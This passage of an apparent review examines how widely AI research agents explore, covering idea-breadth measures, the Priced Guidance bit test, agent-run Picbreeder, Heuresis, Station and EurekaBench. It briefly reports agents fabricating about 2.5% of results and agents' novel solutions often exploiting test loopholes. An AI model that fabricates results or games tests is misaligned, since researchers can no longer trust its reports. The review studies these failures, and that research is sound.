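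To compare ideas, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so identical texts are 0 apart. They then calculated four measures:

- Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. If three ideas are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 apart, their breadth is 0.5.
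- Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers.
- Frontier coverage is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year (the top 10%) that appear somewhere in the pooled ideas.
- Potential impact is the average citation score of the 20 human papers closest to an idea.

The human comparison for breadth is the starting papers, and for the other three it is later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

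| Measure | Model ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Potential impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The models' ideas were narrower than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were very slightly broader, though not significantly. More elaborate scaffolds helped only a little. Literature search moved ideas further from their starting papers, but it didn't consistently bring them closer to the next year's topics.

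Four of the five models are small open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounts for about 1% of the runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its breadth of 0.518 was the lowest of the five, but its ideas were the only ones to match human papers on potential impact. That measure is weak, however, since among human papers it correlates at only 0.155 with the citations a paper actually received.

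The gap in exploration distance is partly due to how the comparison was set up. A human paper may cite one of the starting papers only for a dataset or a definition and be about something else, while the agents had to build on all five. Embedding distance is also only a proxy for novelty. An idea that contradicts a paper lies close to it because it uses much the same words, while a muddled idea on another subject lies far away. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, moved furthest from the starting papers, and GPT-5.4 moved least. Weaker models might explore more, but they may also just drift off the subject. These objections apply less to the breadth result, because an agent that drifted at random would have scored well on breadth.

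### Claims that nothing happens

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago, took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. Twenty-six language models received the puzzles and their background, but not the scientists' hypotheses, and proposed their own. Then 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the models' hypotheses, returning 25,139 sets of ratings.

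Ordinary chat models proposed hypotheses similar to one another's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed a wider range. This similarity is therefore less of a concern for today's best models, although the data aren't enough to firmly conclude whether reasoning models' hypotheses are as varied as scientists' are.

The models had more trouble with null hypotheses, which say that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. An example in AI research would be that a standard training step makes no difference. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, but every model did so even less often, and Bao and colleagues conclude that none proposes them spontaneously. They think this is because scientists rarely publish null hypotheses, failed experiments or abandoned projects, so models rarely read about them.

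The difference may have another cause. The scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have written theirs after finding no effect. The models were given only a puzzle, and a puzzle suggests there is something to explain. A model that knew the results might propose more null hypotheses, and one explicitly asked for them almost certainly would, but an agent choosing its own experiments gets no such request.

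Scientists gave lower novelty scores to ideas that resembled their own, so a high novelty score may partly reflect how far an idea is from the rater's own work. Yet they were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. When they decided whether to adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty.

### How much help does a model need to reach a real idea?

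Breadth doesn't show whether a model could have found the ideas that researchers later had. Sampling from the model until it produces one would take far too long, because the chance of reproducing any particular paper is tiny. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) introduces a way to put a lower bound on that chance.

The method resembles Twenty Questions. The model under test asks multiple-choice questions about a paper it hasn't seen and assigns each possible answer a probability in advance. A second model that knows the paper's idea picks the answers. If the model under test gave the chosen answer a probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10. When the model under test concludes that it has identified the idea, a third model judges whether it matches.

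Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, the 2015 image-recognition network that introduced the kind of shortcut connections that transformers use. In their simplified example, the model's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns probabilities of 45% to language, 25% to robotics and 30% to computer vision. The answer is computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30 ≈ 1.74 bits. After two more questions, the model proposes the shortcuts, bringing the total to 7.38 bits.

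The total can be turned into a probability. Suppose that nobody answers the questions, and the model picks each answer at random using its own probabilities. The chance that it picks the same three answers is 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 170. It might also reach the idea by another route, so its chance of finding ResNet without help is at least that high. Averaged over guided runs, if K is the cost of a run, the rule is

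P(finding the idea without help) ≥ E[2^−K]

Each ten bits saved raises this lower limit about a thousandfold.

Real papers cost much more. One of them, SkillNet, describes a shared library of skills for AI agents. The table shows how Claude Fable 5 arrived at that idea.

| Bits spent so far | What the model had worked out |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field: memory and knowledge for language agents |
| 32.8 | A library of reusable skills |
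| 48.2 | A shared hub, with a model checking the contributions |
| 62.0 | A structure that records how skills relate to one another |
| 64.1 | The finished idea, which the judge accepted |

Wen and colleagues ran the test on 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after screening out any that a model could recall from the title. The median was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight GLM 5.3.

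Seventy bits correspond to a chance of about 1 in 10²¹. The chance can be this small without the task being hopeless because it concerns one particular paper, just as the chance that a novelist writes any particular good sentence is tiny. A better guide or better questions would also reduce the number of bits. The test included no human researchers, so nobody knows how many bits an expert would need. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models.

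Opus 5 found the general area of an idea much more easily than the concept that defined it. On the papers where it succeeded, it used an average of 72.2 bits, of which 11.6 went to finding the right part of the field and 43.7, the largest share, to finding missing keywords. In about a fifth of the keyword steps, none of the phrases it offered was right, and the guide had to confirm the first two letters of the correct phrase.

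Three models together did better than any one of them. If a system picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra at random for each attempt, it needs at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits more for each paper than the best model for that paper. The median fell to 55.8 bits, which raises the lower limit on the chance of success by a factor of about 18,000. The models therefore differ in which ideas they produce most easily, and a laboratory could use this difference to get more varied ideas.

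### Ways to spread the ideas out

Changing what a model reads can also vary its ideas. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 machine-learning ideas with ten open models. Each model wrote some ideas from a topic alone and the rest from the topic plus eight papers, chosen by one of five methods, such as similarity to the topic or number of citations. With the models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. But when Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers, four of the five methods gave 10.2–18.1% more diversity than using no papers. Average quality and novelty changed much less.

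To measure each paper's influence, researchers removed one paper at a time and recorded how much the model's predictions for the words of its idea changed. In 79% of ideas, the same one or two papers had the most influence on every part, from the motivation to the plan for testing it. Models also relied too heavily on whichever paper came first, even after the researchers shuffled the order. Giving an agent more papers in one prompt may therefore do little for variety, but giving it different papers each time can help. This benefit may not last, because with the 2026 versions of the same models, ideas written without papers had become so much more varied that reading papers no longer helped on average.

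In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to have. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into short descriptions of methods and grouped these into 273 recurring building blocks called idea atoms. They then trained one small model to score coherence, which is how likely a set of atoms is to appear together in a paper, and another to score availability, which is how close the set is to what some group of existing authors already works on. The system ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms, favouring high coherence and low availability, and a language model wrote up the top 300 as proposals.

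For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 chose 300 combinations from the same list of atoms. Artiles and colleagues measured variety as an effective number of distinct ideas, which is 300 if no two ideas share an atom and 1 if all 300 are the same.

| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Effective number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude, in 300 separate requests | 56.5 |
| Claude, all in one request | 197.9 |
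| High coherence and low availability | 225.2 |
| At random | 250.4 |

Much of the clustering went away once Claude could see its whole list. Si's agent repeated itself even though it could see its earlier titles, but it used a 2024 model and had to produce more than ten times as many ideas.

Ten raters gave the new system's ideas an average quality score of 4.03, the same as Claude's. But they gave random combinations 3.75, higher than the 3.68 for ideas chosen by Google's Gemini. Either there were too few ratings to tell good ideas from bad ones, or the model that wrote up the combinations can make almost anything sound reasonable.

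A test on later papers is more informative. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations, under 1%. When it picked by coherence alone, it found 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of the 762 had already appeared in earlier papers, however. Of the 1,411 combinations that were new in 2025, the system found 29, against about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to low availability raised this to 40, but more weight lowered it to 16. The 300 proposals used a still heavier weight. Nobody yet knows whether those proposals are good, and these results don't show that they are bad, since the system deliberately chose ideas that researchers were unlikely to publish soon.

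A low availability score can also mean that researchers tried something, failed and never published it. The system can only recombine atoms that already exist, so it couldn't have supplied the defining concepts that the models in Wen's test lacked.

Ideas can also become less varied as agents develop them. Artiles and colleagues had agents refine ten of Claude's ideas, run experiments and write reports. Two of the ideas were about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but eight of the reports were. None of the ten ideas from the new system turned into interpretability projects.

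### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea's research question and method with those in the five starting papers. About 90% of the ideas had a new method, but only 10.5% had a new research question. New questions were more common in sociology and business. In computer science, mathematics and physics, the agents almost always kept an existing question.

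This fits the pattern in Anthropic's own engineering, where people still set most of the goals and Claude works out how to reach them. But a method counted as "new" here if it was missing from five papers, so it could have been standard elsewhere. The agents also had those five papers to build on, so keeping the papers' research question was a reasonable way to do the task. Many human follow-up papers also keep the original question, and Tang and Yang give no comparable count for them.

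## Do AI agents explore widely when they choose their own direction?

The agents that kept to existing research questions had each started with five papers to build on, which may have discouraged them from looking elsewhere. A purer test of exploration is to give agents no goal and record where they go. Earle and colleagues did this by rebuilding Picbreeder, a website where people bred images they liked, and replacing the people with vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text.

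### Picbreeder without people

In each session, an agent breeds images as people did, without being told what to make. It starts from random images or from one in the shared archive, and at the end it publishes one image with a title. To choose from the archive, the agent sees 100 images, including highly rated, popular, recent and random ones. Other copies of the model supply the ratings. Earle and colleagues first let the agents decide when to publish, but the agents published quickly and stopped, so the researchers fixed each session at 20 rounds, slightly below the human average.

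Each run had 2,000 sessions and produced as many images, and the researchers repeated each setting with six random seeds. They compared the archives with the original human one on four measures:

- Semantic recall is how well the images match the names of 1,824 common objects.
- Visual coverage is how spread out the images are. An embedding model turns each image into a point. The researchers choose 100 widely spaced points and enlarge equal circles around them until the circles contain every image. The final radius is the coverage.
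- Semantic coverage is the same calculation for one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree of images branches. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

In the default setting, an agent remembers one earlier step and has no special personality. The table shows averages.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
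|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 75% of selection steps random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
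| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| No agent, every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

By default, the agents' images were nearly as recognisable as people's, but hardly more varied than images chosen at random. The agents kept branching from the same few images, and their archives contained dozens of slight variations on forms such as a fox or a fishbone. They also seemed to take smaller steps. In one human lineage, the published images went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. A similar car made by the agents descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. This single pair of lineages illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it.

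### Random choices, memory and personalities

Making a quarter of the selection steps random gave more varied images that were just as recognisable. More randomness than that made the images less recognisable. It also barely changed which images the agents branched from, because the agents still chose those themselves and kept picking their favourites.

More memory did not reliably increase variety. Agents with no memory often published duplicates, and remembering a single step largely fixed this. With ten steps of memory, variety fell again, and several runs filled up with near-photographic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that agents become more committed to their existing aims when they read their own earlier reasoning. Variety recovered when agents remembered the whole session, but the researchers had also asked those agents to explain how their image differed from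 the archive, which could account for the recovery.

Agents that work towards a score have a similar problem with memory. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found that they make fewer and smaller edits as their history grows. Periodically erasing everything except the best candidate improved results by up to 39% over a single agent and up to 15% over parallel agents, across four tasks. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) split an agent into copies that kept its files but began with an empty conversation, then continued from the highest-scoring copy. Over 13 long tasks, this scored 66.0% higher than a single run and 44.4% higher than the best of several independent runs, with the same compute. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from the agent's context, which a scaffold can change.

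Earle and colleagues had a model write 1,000 personality traits and gave each session one at random. With only ten personalities, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that was looking for terracotta red published many almost identical red swatches. With 1,000, an agent was unlikely to find its own kind of image among the 100 images on offer, so it probably had to continue from something another personality had liked.

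The setting with many personalities matched people on semantic coverage (0.734 against 0.730, well within the margin of error), but 10–20% of the images in its archives were busy, mostly grey, noise-like patterns that hardly appeared in other settings. These made up 200 to 400 images per run, enough to affect a measure based on 100 circles. A model captioning a pattern with no subject may describe it differently each time, which would make the captions look varied. Earle and colleagues compare these images to adversarial examples. Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on captions, was slightly below the human level.

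The archive with 1,000 personalities is still the fairest comparison with people, because Picbreeder's variety came from many different users. One person who did all 2,000 sessions would probably repeat themselves too. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports that people seem better at turning lucky accidents into sustained discoveries, while agents notice interesting patterns but get trapped in them. This is the researchers' own reading of the images and lineages, and they have not yet asked independent judges to compare the archives.

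The agents produced an image of a skull without aiming for one. Small changes to the network that generated it changed the image smoothly, whereas a skull made directly by gradient descent broke up more. The skull that people had bred still changed most smoothly. This fits Woolley and Stanley's view that searching directly for a target produces networks that are harder to build on.

Most of these results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse, focusing more narrowly on perfecting particular images. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards noise, and two open-weight Qwen models produced mostly noise. The decline from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is only one comparison, and the newer model might do better with a different prompt, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will explore better.

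### Six ways to search for a training method

Unlike Picbreeder, machine-learning experiments give an agent evidence about whether its choices are good, because each run produces a score. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies in three areas: pretraining language models, reinforcement learning, and making a model forget specific information. One was greedy, one evolved several separate populations, and two, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore, kept an archive. The other two, Curiosity and Omni, were designed to search for new directions.

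Across 3,222 scored runs, no idea was rated "Original", and only a few were rated "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of these more novel ideas reached a top ten by quality, in any area and with any strategy.

The six strategies did change the kind of ideas that came out. On a plot of quality against novelty, the frontier consists of the ideas that no other idea beats on both. A better way of exploring would push the frontier outwards, giving ideas that are newer at the same quality or better at the same novelty. These strategies only moved ideas behind the frontier or along it, so a team could choose more novelty but had to accept worse results. Zou and colleagues likewise found that agents whose programs varied more did not get better scores.

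The researchers also confirmed 40 fabricated results in 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5%. Fabrication matters more in a search that rewards novelty, because a faked result can look like a surprisingly good new idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined agents' best solutions to AI research tasks and concluded that agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the test than to have a valid new approach.

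### How far to trust a novelty rating

The labels in *Heuresis* grade an idea by how closely it resembles earlier work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) makes this kind of judgment at scale. Three Claude models search the web for earlier papers, name the closest ones, and score each idea from 1 to 100. A score of 21–40 means a close variant, such as a known method with a different dataset, 41–60 means a combination that no single earlier method contains, and 61–80 means most of the idea has no close published counterpart. Each model rates every idea twice. The models score surprise separately, because an idea can be far from earlier work and still be obvious.

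Novelty ratings can err in either direction. A judge that misses an earlier paper will rate an old idea as new, as happened with the model-written proposals that experts traced to their sources. That error would inflate the count of original ideas, so it can't explain why *Heuresis* found none. *Beyond Final Scores* also found little novelty. It sorted 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model at each task, and only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after people had reviewed the labels. The largest group, 44.0%, added several known techniques to a standard approach. Because the study sorted only the best attempts, it would have missed a novel idea that scored worse than another attempt.

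The standard could also be too strict. Most published papers by people resemble earlier work too, so few of them would be rated "Original" on such a scale. Bao and colleagues found that automated judges agree only weakly with experts, so the absolute count is less reliable than the comparison between strategies, which were all rated on the same scale.

Novel ideas may also score worse only because known methods have had years of tuning. Many good human ideas would also score worse than tuned methods at first.

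*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared agents' solutions to machine-learning competitions with those of human competitors. It found that agents did reach unfamiliar approaches, not just early ideas that people had abandoned, but that novelty didn't bring better results. The researchers also examined what happened when agents refined 92 attempts that ranked in both the most novel fifth and the least effective fifth. The next version was less novel in 53.8% of cases, and the median improvement was zero. Because the researchers chose these attempts for their poor results, the figures don't show how often novel approaches fail, only that further work by the agent seldom made them effective.

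### A quality-diversity search for ideas

*IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to research ideas, aiming for a set that is both good and varied. Its agents develop ideas in lineages, revise weak ones after criticism, and compare each new idea with finished ideas, their ancestors and rejected proposals.

Its measure, Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and differ enough from one another. If a system proposes ten ideas and four pass the threshold, but two of those four are near-copies, its Yield is 3.

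On 32 computer-science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best earlier method, and it had a Yield above zero on eight times as many topics, so the comparison method can have succeeded on at most four. If both figures refer to the same method, IDEAgent produced only about half as many good, distinct ideas per successful topic as that method did (3.89 / 8 ≈ 0.49), and its advantage came from succeeding on many more topics.

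A high Yield doesn't show that a system would avoid the trade-off between novelty and quality, however, because Yield is measured on proposals. *Heuresis* found that trade-off in ideas it had tested by running them. In the earlier comparison with researchers, Claude's proposals were no longer more novel than the researchers' once people had carried them out.

### Ten weeks with one agent

The picture-breeding agents had no experimental results to correct them, and an agent that sees its experiments fail might change direction. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks while it tested roughly a hundred ideas, using 2,400 hours of graphics-card time. The agent had to improve an image-recognition transformer. These networks normally compare different parts of a picture, but this one could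 compare only channels, the features that the network computes across the whole picture, so standard recipes didn't apply directly. The agent made one change at a time and kept it only if accuracy rose.

Its first idea, adding a standard component to each block, raised accuracy on a set of small images from 69.7% to 91.1%. Final accuracy on this set was 96.6%, so the first idea produced about four-fifths of the total gain. During the long plateau that followed the early gains, only six of 29 ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

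The agent got off the plateau after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers. The share of its ideas that changed the network's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. But they rewrote its instructions at the same time to permit code changes and require it to base its ideas on the literature, so they can't tell how much the papers contributed.

Whenever a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small, safe changes for several turns and didn't try another bold idea until someone prompted it, even when its instructions allowed one. Near the end, it adapted Linformer, a published method, and gained 0.26 points on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Its next five ideas were narrow variations on that method, and all failed. During this stretch its notes included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it then proposed another variation.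 It never went back to an earlier version it had abandoned. Agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even after the researchers had required a minimum period of exploration.

Safdar and Saadeldin think the workflow caused most of the caution, because a rule of keeping only improvements is hill climbing whatever the agent prefers. They attribute the retreat after failures to the model. They inferred this split from the log and didn't test it by changing the rule. The retreat may have been reasonable, because under this rule a failed bold idea leaves nothing to build on, while a small change had about a one in five chance of helping even on the plateau. No human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison, and another run of the same agent might have gone differently.

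People also prompted some of the agent's bolder ideas. For the last phase, they required bold structural ideas and listed five example directions, and the agent's ideas included versions of all five. The agent did go against convention once, by keeping a single attention "head" where networks of this kind usually have several. It had tested multiple heads twice and found them worse. An earlier paper had reached the same conclusion, so the finding was not new to the field.

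### Many agents at once

Running many agents may not make them explore widely. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People chose the research topics, and the agents shared papers and chat rooms. The most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the agents' 125 core studies on it, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. In separate controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader.

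The 70-point gap exaggerates the difference because the human papers had already been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new contributions. In a blind comparison with ordinary human preprints, two AI judges scored the agents only 0.39 points lower on a ten-point novelty scale. This may understate the gap, since text-only AI judges did badly on other checks in the same study.

### From pictures and small runs to a leading laboratory

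Breeding pictures is very different from training language models, but the agent in the architecture study also tended to stay near a favourite, even though failed experiments gave it a reason to move on. The picture experiments may exaggerate this tendency. Agents given long histories can mix up or misdescribe the images, so some of the repetition may come from misperceiving them.

Small training runs are closer to the work of a leading laboratory, but their results don't transfer reliably. In the architecture study, a technique that mixes training images hurt accuracy on the first dataset but helped on the next, which had ten times as many categories and was used to train a network about four times larger. The agent kept its old settings until a person told it to tune them again. A search like the one in *Heuresis* could reject good ideas because they fail in small runs.

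Laboratories also have people who choose different problems for different agents, so the variety doesn't have to come from any single agent. Laboratories can add the remedies that worked in these experiments, such as clearing an agent's history, running separate copies and giving the copies different personalities. Full automation would remove the people and leave only these remedies. In the picture experiments, some of the variety was noise even with 1,000 personalities.

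The results also depend on which models were tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, *Heuresis* appeared in June 2026, and Safdar and Saadeldin describe their model only as a frontier one. Leading laboratories now have stronger models than any of these. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models propose a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, which suggests that newer models might explore better, but Gemini 3 Pro's fixations suggest the opposite. Earle and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can repeat the Picbreeder test with a newer model.

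## Can AI agents carry an open research question through to a discovery?

An agent that keeps returning to the same research directions may still make progress if someone gives it a good question. Researchers have tested this by giving agents questions that people had recently worked on, without the answers, and checking how far the agents got. In the most successful test, agents recovered most of what the human researchers had found. In another, the people who had posed the questions rejected everything the agents wrote.

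### Most of a paper's findings, from its question

The best result comes from Station, a simulated research community of AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Station the main research questions of three papers chosen for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They withheld the papers' findings and blocked web access, but supplied the materials needed to study each question, such as a trained network. Before the runs, they split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims. They counted a claim as recovered if the agents' final report stated much the same thing and gave evidence for it.

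Each run has six agents, of which three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives an update and responds once. The agents choose their own directions, send experiments to a coding assistant, write to each other, and publish papers in a shared archive if an AI reviewer accepts them. At the end, another agent turns the archive into a report of about 8,000 words.

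| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a network that plays a box-pushing game form plans, though nobody trained it to? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Can a few underlying patterns account for most of a language model's outputs? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

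In Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system, one agent delegates work to others. The ranges for The AI Scientist cover three different language models. Codex and The AI Scientist received the same questions as Station and at least as much experiment time. Station wrote more text than Codex, but that doesn't explain its lead, because it had already recovered 61.2% of the claims after 100 ticks, when it had written roughly as much as Codex.

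Du and Chung added two mechanisms to Station to counter what they call the streetlight effect, the tendency to study whatever is easiest to study. The first is a Supervisor, a GPT agent that can no longer run experiments or publish. The other agents must send it a proposal explaining why a human researcher would care about their direction, and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may not suggest directions. It is instructed to refuse almost every request to switch early, even after bugs and negative results, unless the direction has become impossible to pursue.

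The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 takes over for three turns and reviews the agent's work in the role of an outside human expert, checking, for example, whether the agent is hopping between directions or overclaiming. One agent had been analysing how the game-playing network tracks fixed walls. After a review, it applied the same analysis to the movable boxes, which brought it back to the question of planning.

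Without the two mechanisms, Station's score on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was largest for findings that require an agent to build on an earlier result by altering the plans it has found inside the network and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. The average research project also shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. They also tested only one question, with three runs.

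Even without them, Station recovered three times as much as the best competing system on that question. About two-thirds of its lead therefore comes from something else, perhaps the mix of models, the shared archive or the freedom to pursue several directions at once. Du and Chung say their experiments can't separate the effects of these. Adding agents is not enough. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

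Persistence also had limits, as the last 200 ticks raised the average only from 61.2% to 62.7%, and the findings still missing were mostly the deeper ones. In the planning task, agents found the network's plans but never discovered that it plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. In the language-model task, they recovered every claim about the pattern's existence but only 18.5% of those about what it can be used for. In the memory task, they rarely explained how the networks suddenly forget old information. They put much of their effort into improving the networks' memory, attracted by its clear score even though nobody had asked them to raise it.

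The agents also proposed directions that the original papers hadn't covered. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of these proposals and scored three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

### How much of the answer was in the question?

The language-model question was whether a model's outputs have a "low-rank structure" (a few patterns that account for most of the variation) that could support prediction or generation. This gave agents both a phenomenon to look for and a possible use for it, so someone had already suspected that the phenomenon existed. Station did worst on the memory question, where agents had the most freedom and had to train their own networks instead of receiving one to examine.

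The question can't have revealed all the findings, however, because the other systems received it too and recovered far less. They often failed by choosing the wrong thing to measure at the start. Memory of the papers could also have helped, since the planning paper came out in April 2025 and some of the models were trained on later data. But the models couldn't recite most of the findings when Du and Chung asked for them directly, and the other systems used the same models.

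*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that came up with its own research questions and turned them into five papers. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

Du and Chung also ran two tasks with no paper to rediscover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait, such as a liking for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the trait. The agents studied LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds small adjustments to a model's weights. They found that the trait passes on best when the "rank", which limits how complex the adjustments can be, is intermediate. Human researchers reported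 the same pattern in a paper published after the agents' training data ended.

The agents then found that training only the early layers restores the effect at high rank, a result that Du and Chung believe is new. It held for five animals. At rank 128, for example, 4.4% of answers named cats after training all layers, 30.2% after training only the early ones, and 5.7% before any training.

In the other task, agents halved part of the output of a vision-language model's last two layers, which reduced its errors about what is in a picture. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%, though another model gained 12.7 percentage points. This idea, too, closely matched a recent paper by human researchers.

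These results are better evidence of discovery than those from the first three tasks, because no existing answer guided the questions. But the instructions for the first task suggested studying how sensitive the effect is to training settings, and the finding about rank is a result of that kind. In the second task, agents were instructed to find components that cause errors and modify them. Du and Chung ran each task once and picked out the promising findings by hand, so the results don't show how often such findings occur. The finding about rank may also be less important than it looked, because later work found that the pattern disappears if each rank gets its own learning rate and enough data. The agents and the human researchers may therefore have found the same quirk of the training set-up.

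*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much it helps to know what to ask. It contains 26 problems built with scientists from six fields, three of them in computer science. The agent receives a simulator for experiments and an observation that puzzled the experts. It has four hours to find a mechanism that explains the observation, and must also write a program that predicts new measurements. One score measures the predictions, and another is the share of yes-or-no questions, 306 in all, that the mechanism answers. For a problem about Antarctic ice, the questions cover why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

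| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists' current solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' solutions but explained much less. Geng and colleagues then gave Fable 5.1 the list of insight questions in advance for two problems. The insight part of its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on the neuroscience problem and 15.8 on the fusion reactor problem. Telling it only that a good mechanism should also be useful for further exploration raised the insight part by 10.0 and 7.9 points. The test covered only one model and two problems, and because the list is also used for grading, some of the gain may come from tailoring answers to it. Still, much of the gap apparently comes from not knowing which questions a good explanation should answer.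 Geng and colleagues point out that a scientist facing a strange observation has no such list.

### Good ideas, dropped early

The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both using Claude Opus 4.8, had no trouble starting. One had to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that people can adjust separately by changing the model's weights. The other had to design a detector that, without access to the correct answers, warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The researchers who posed the questions, and whose own papers were still unpublished, found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

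The agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses because of poor early results on small or artificial datasets. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work.

An agent that drops every idea that fails a test can lose its good ideas if the tests are weak. As a made-up example, suppose an agent has six ideas, two of which work, and its small experiments detect a working idea only 30% of the time. If it drops each idea after one failure, it loses both good ideas 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If its experiments detect a working idea 80% of the time, it loses both 4% of the time.

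Some early rejections were correct, though. Viet Nguyen, who wrote the detector question and reviewed the agent's paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. Nguyen objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the conclusion that no working signal exists.

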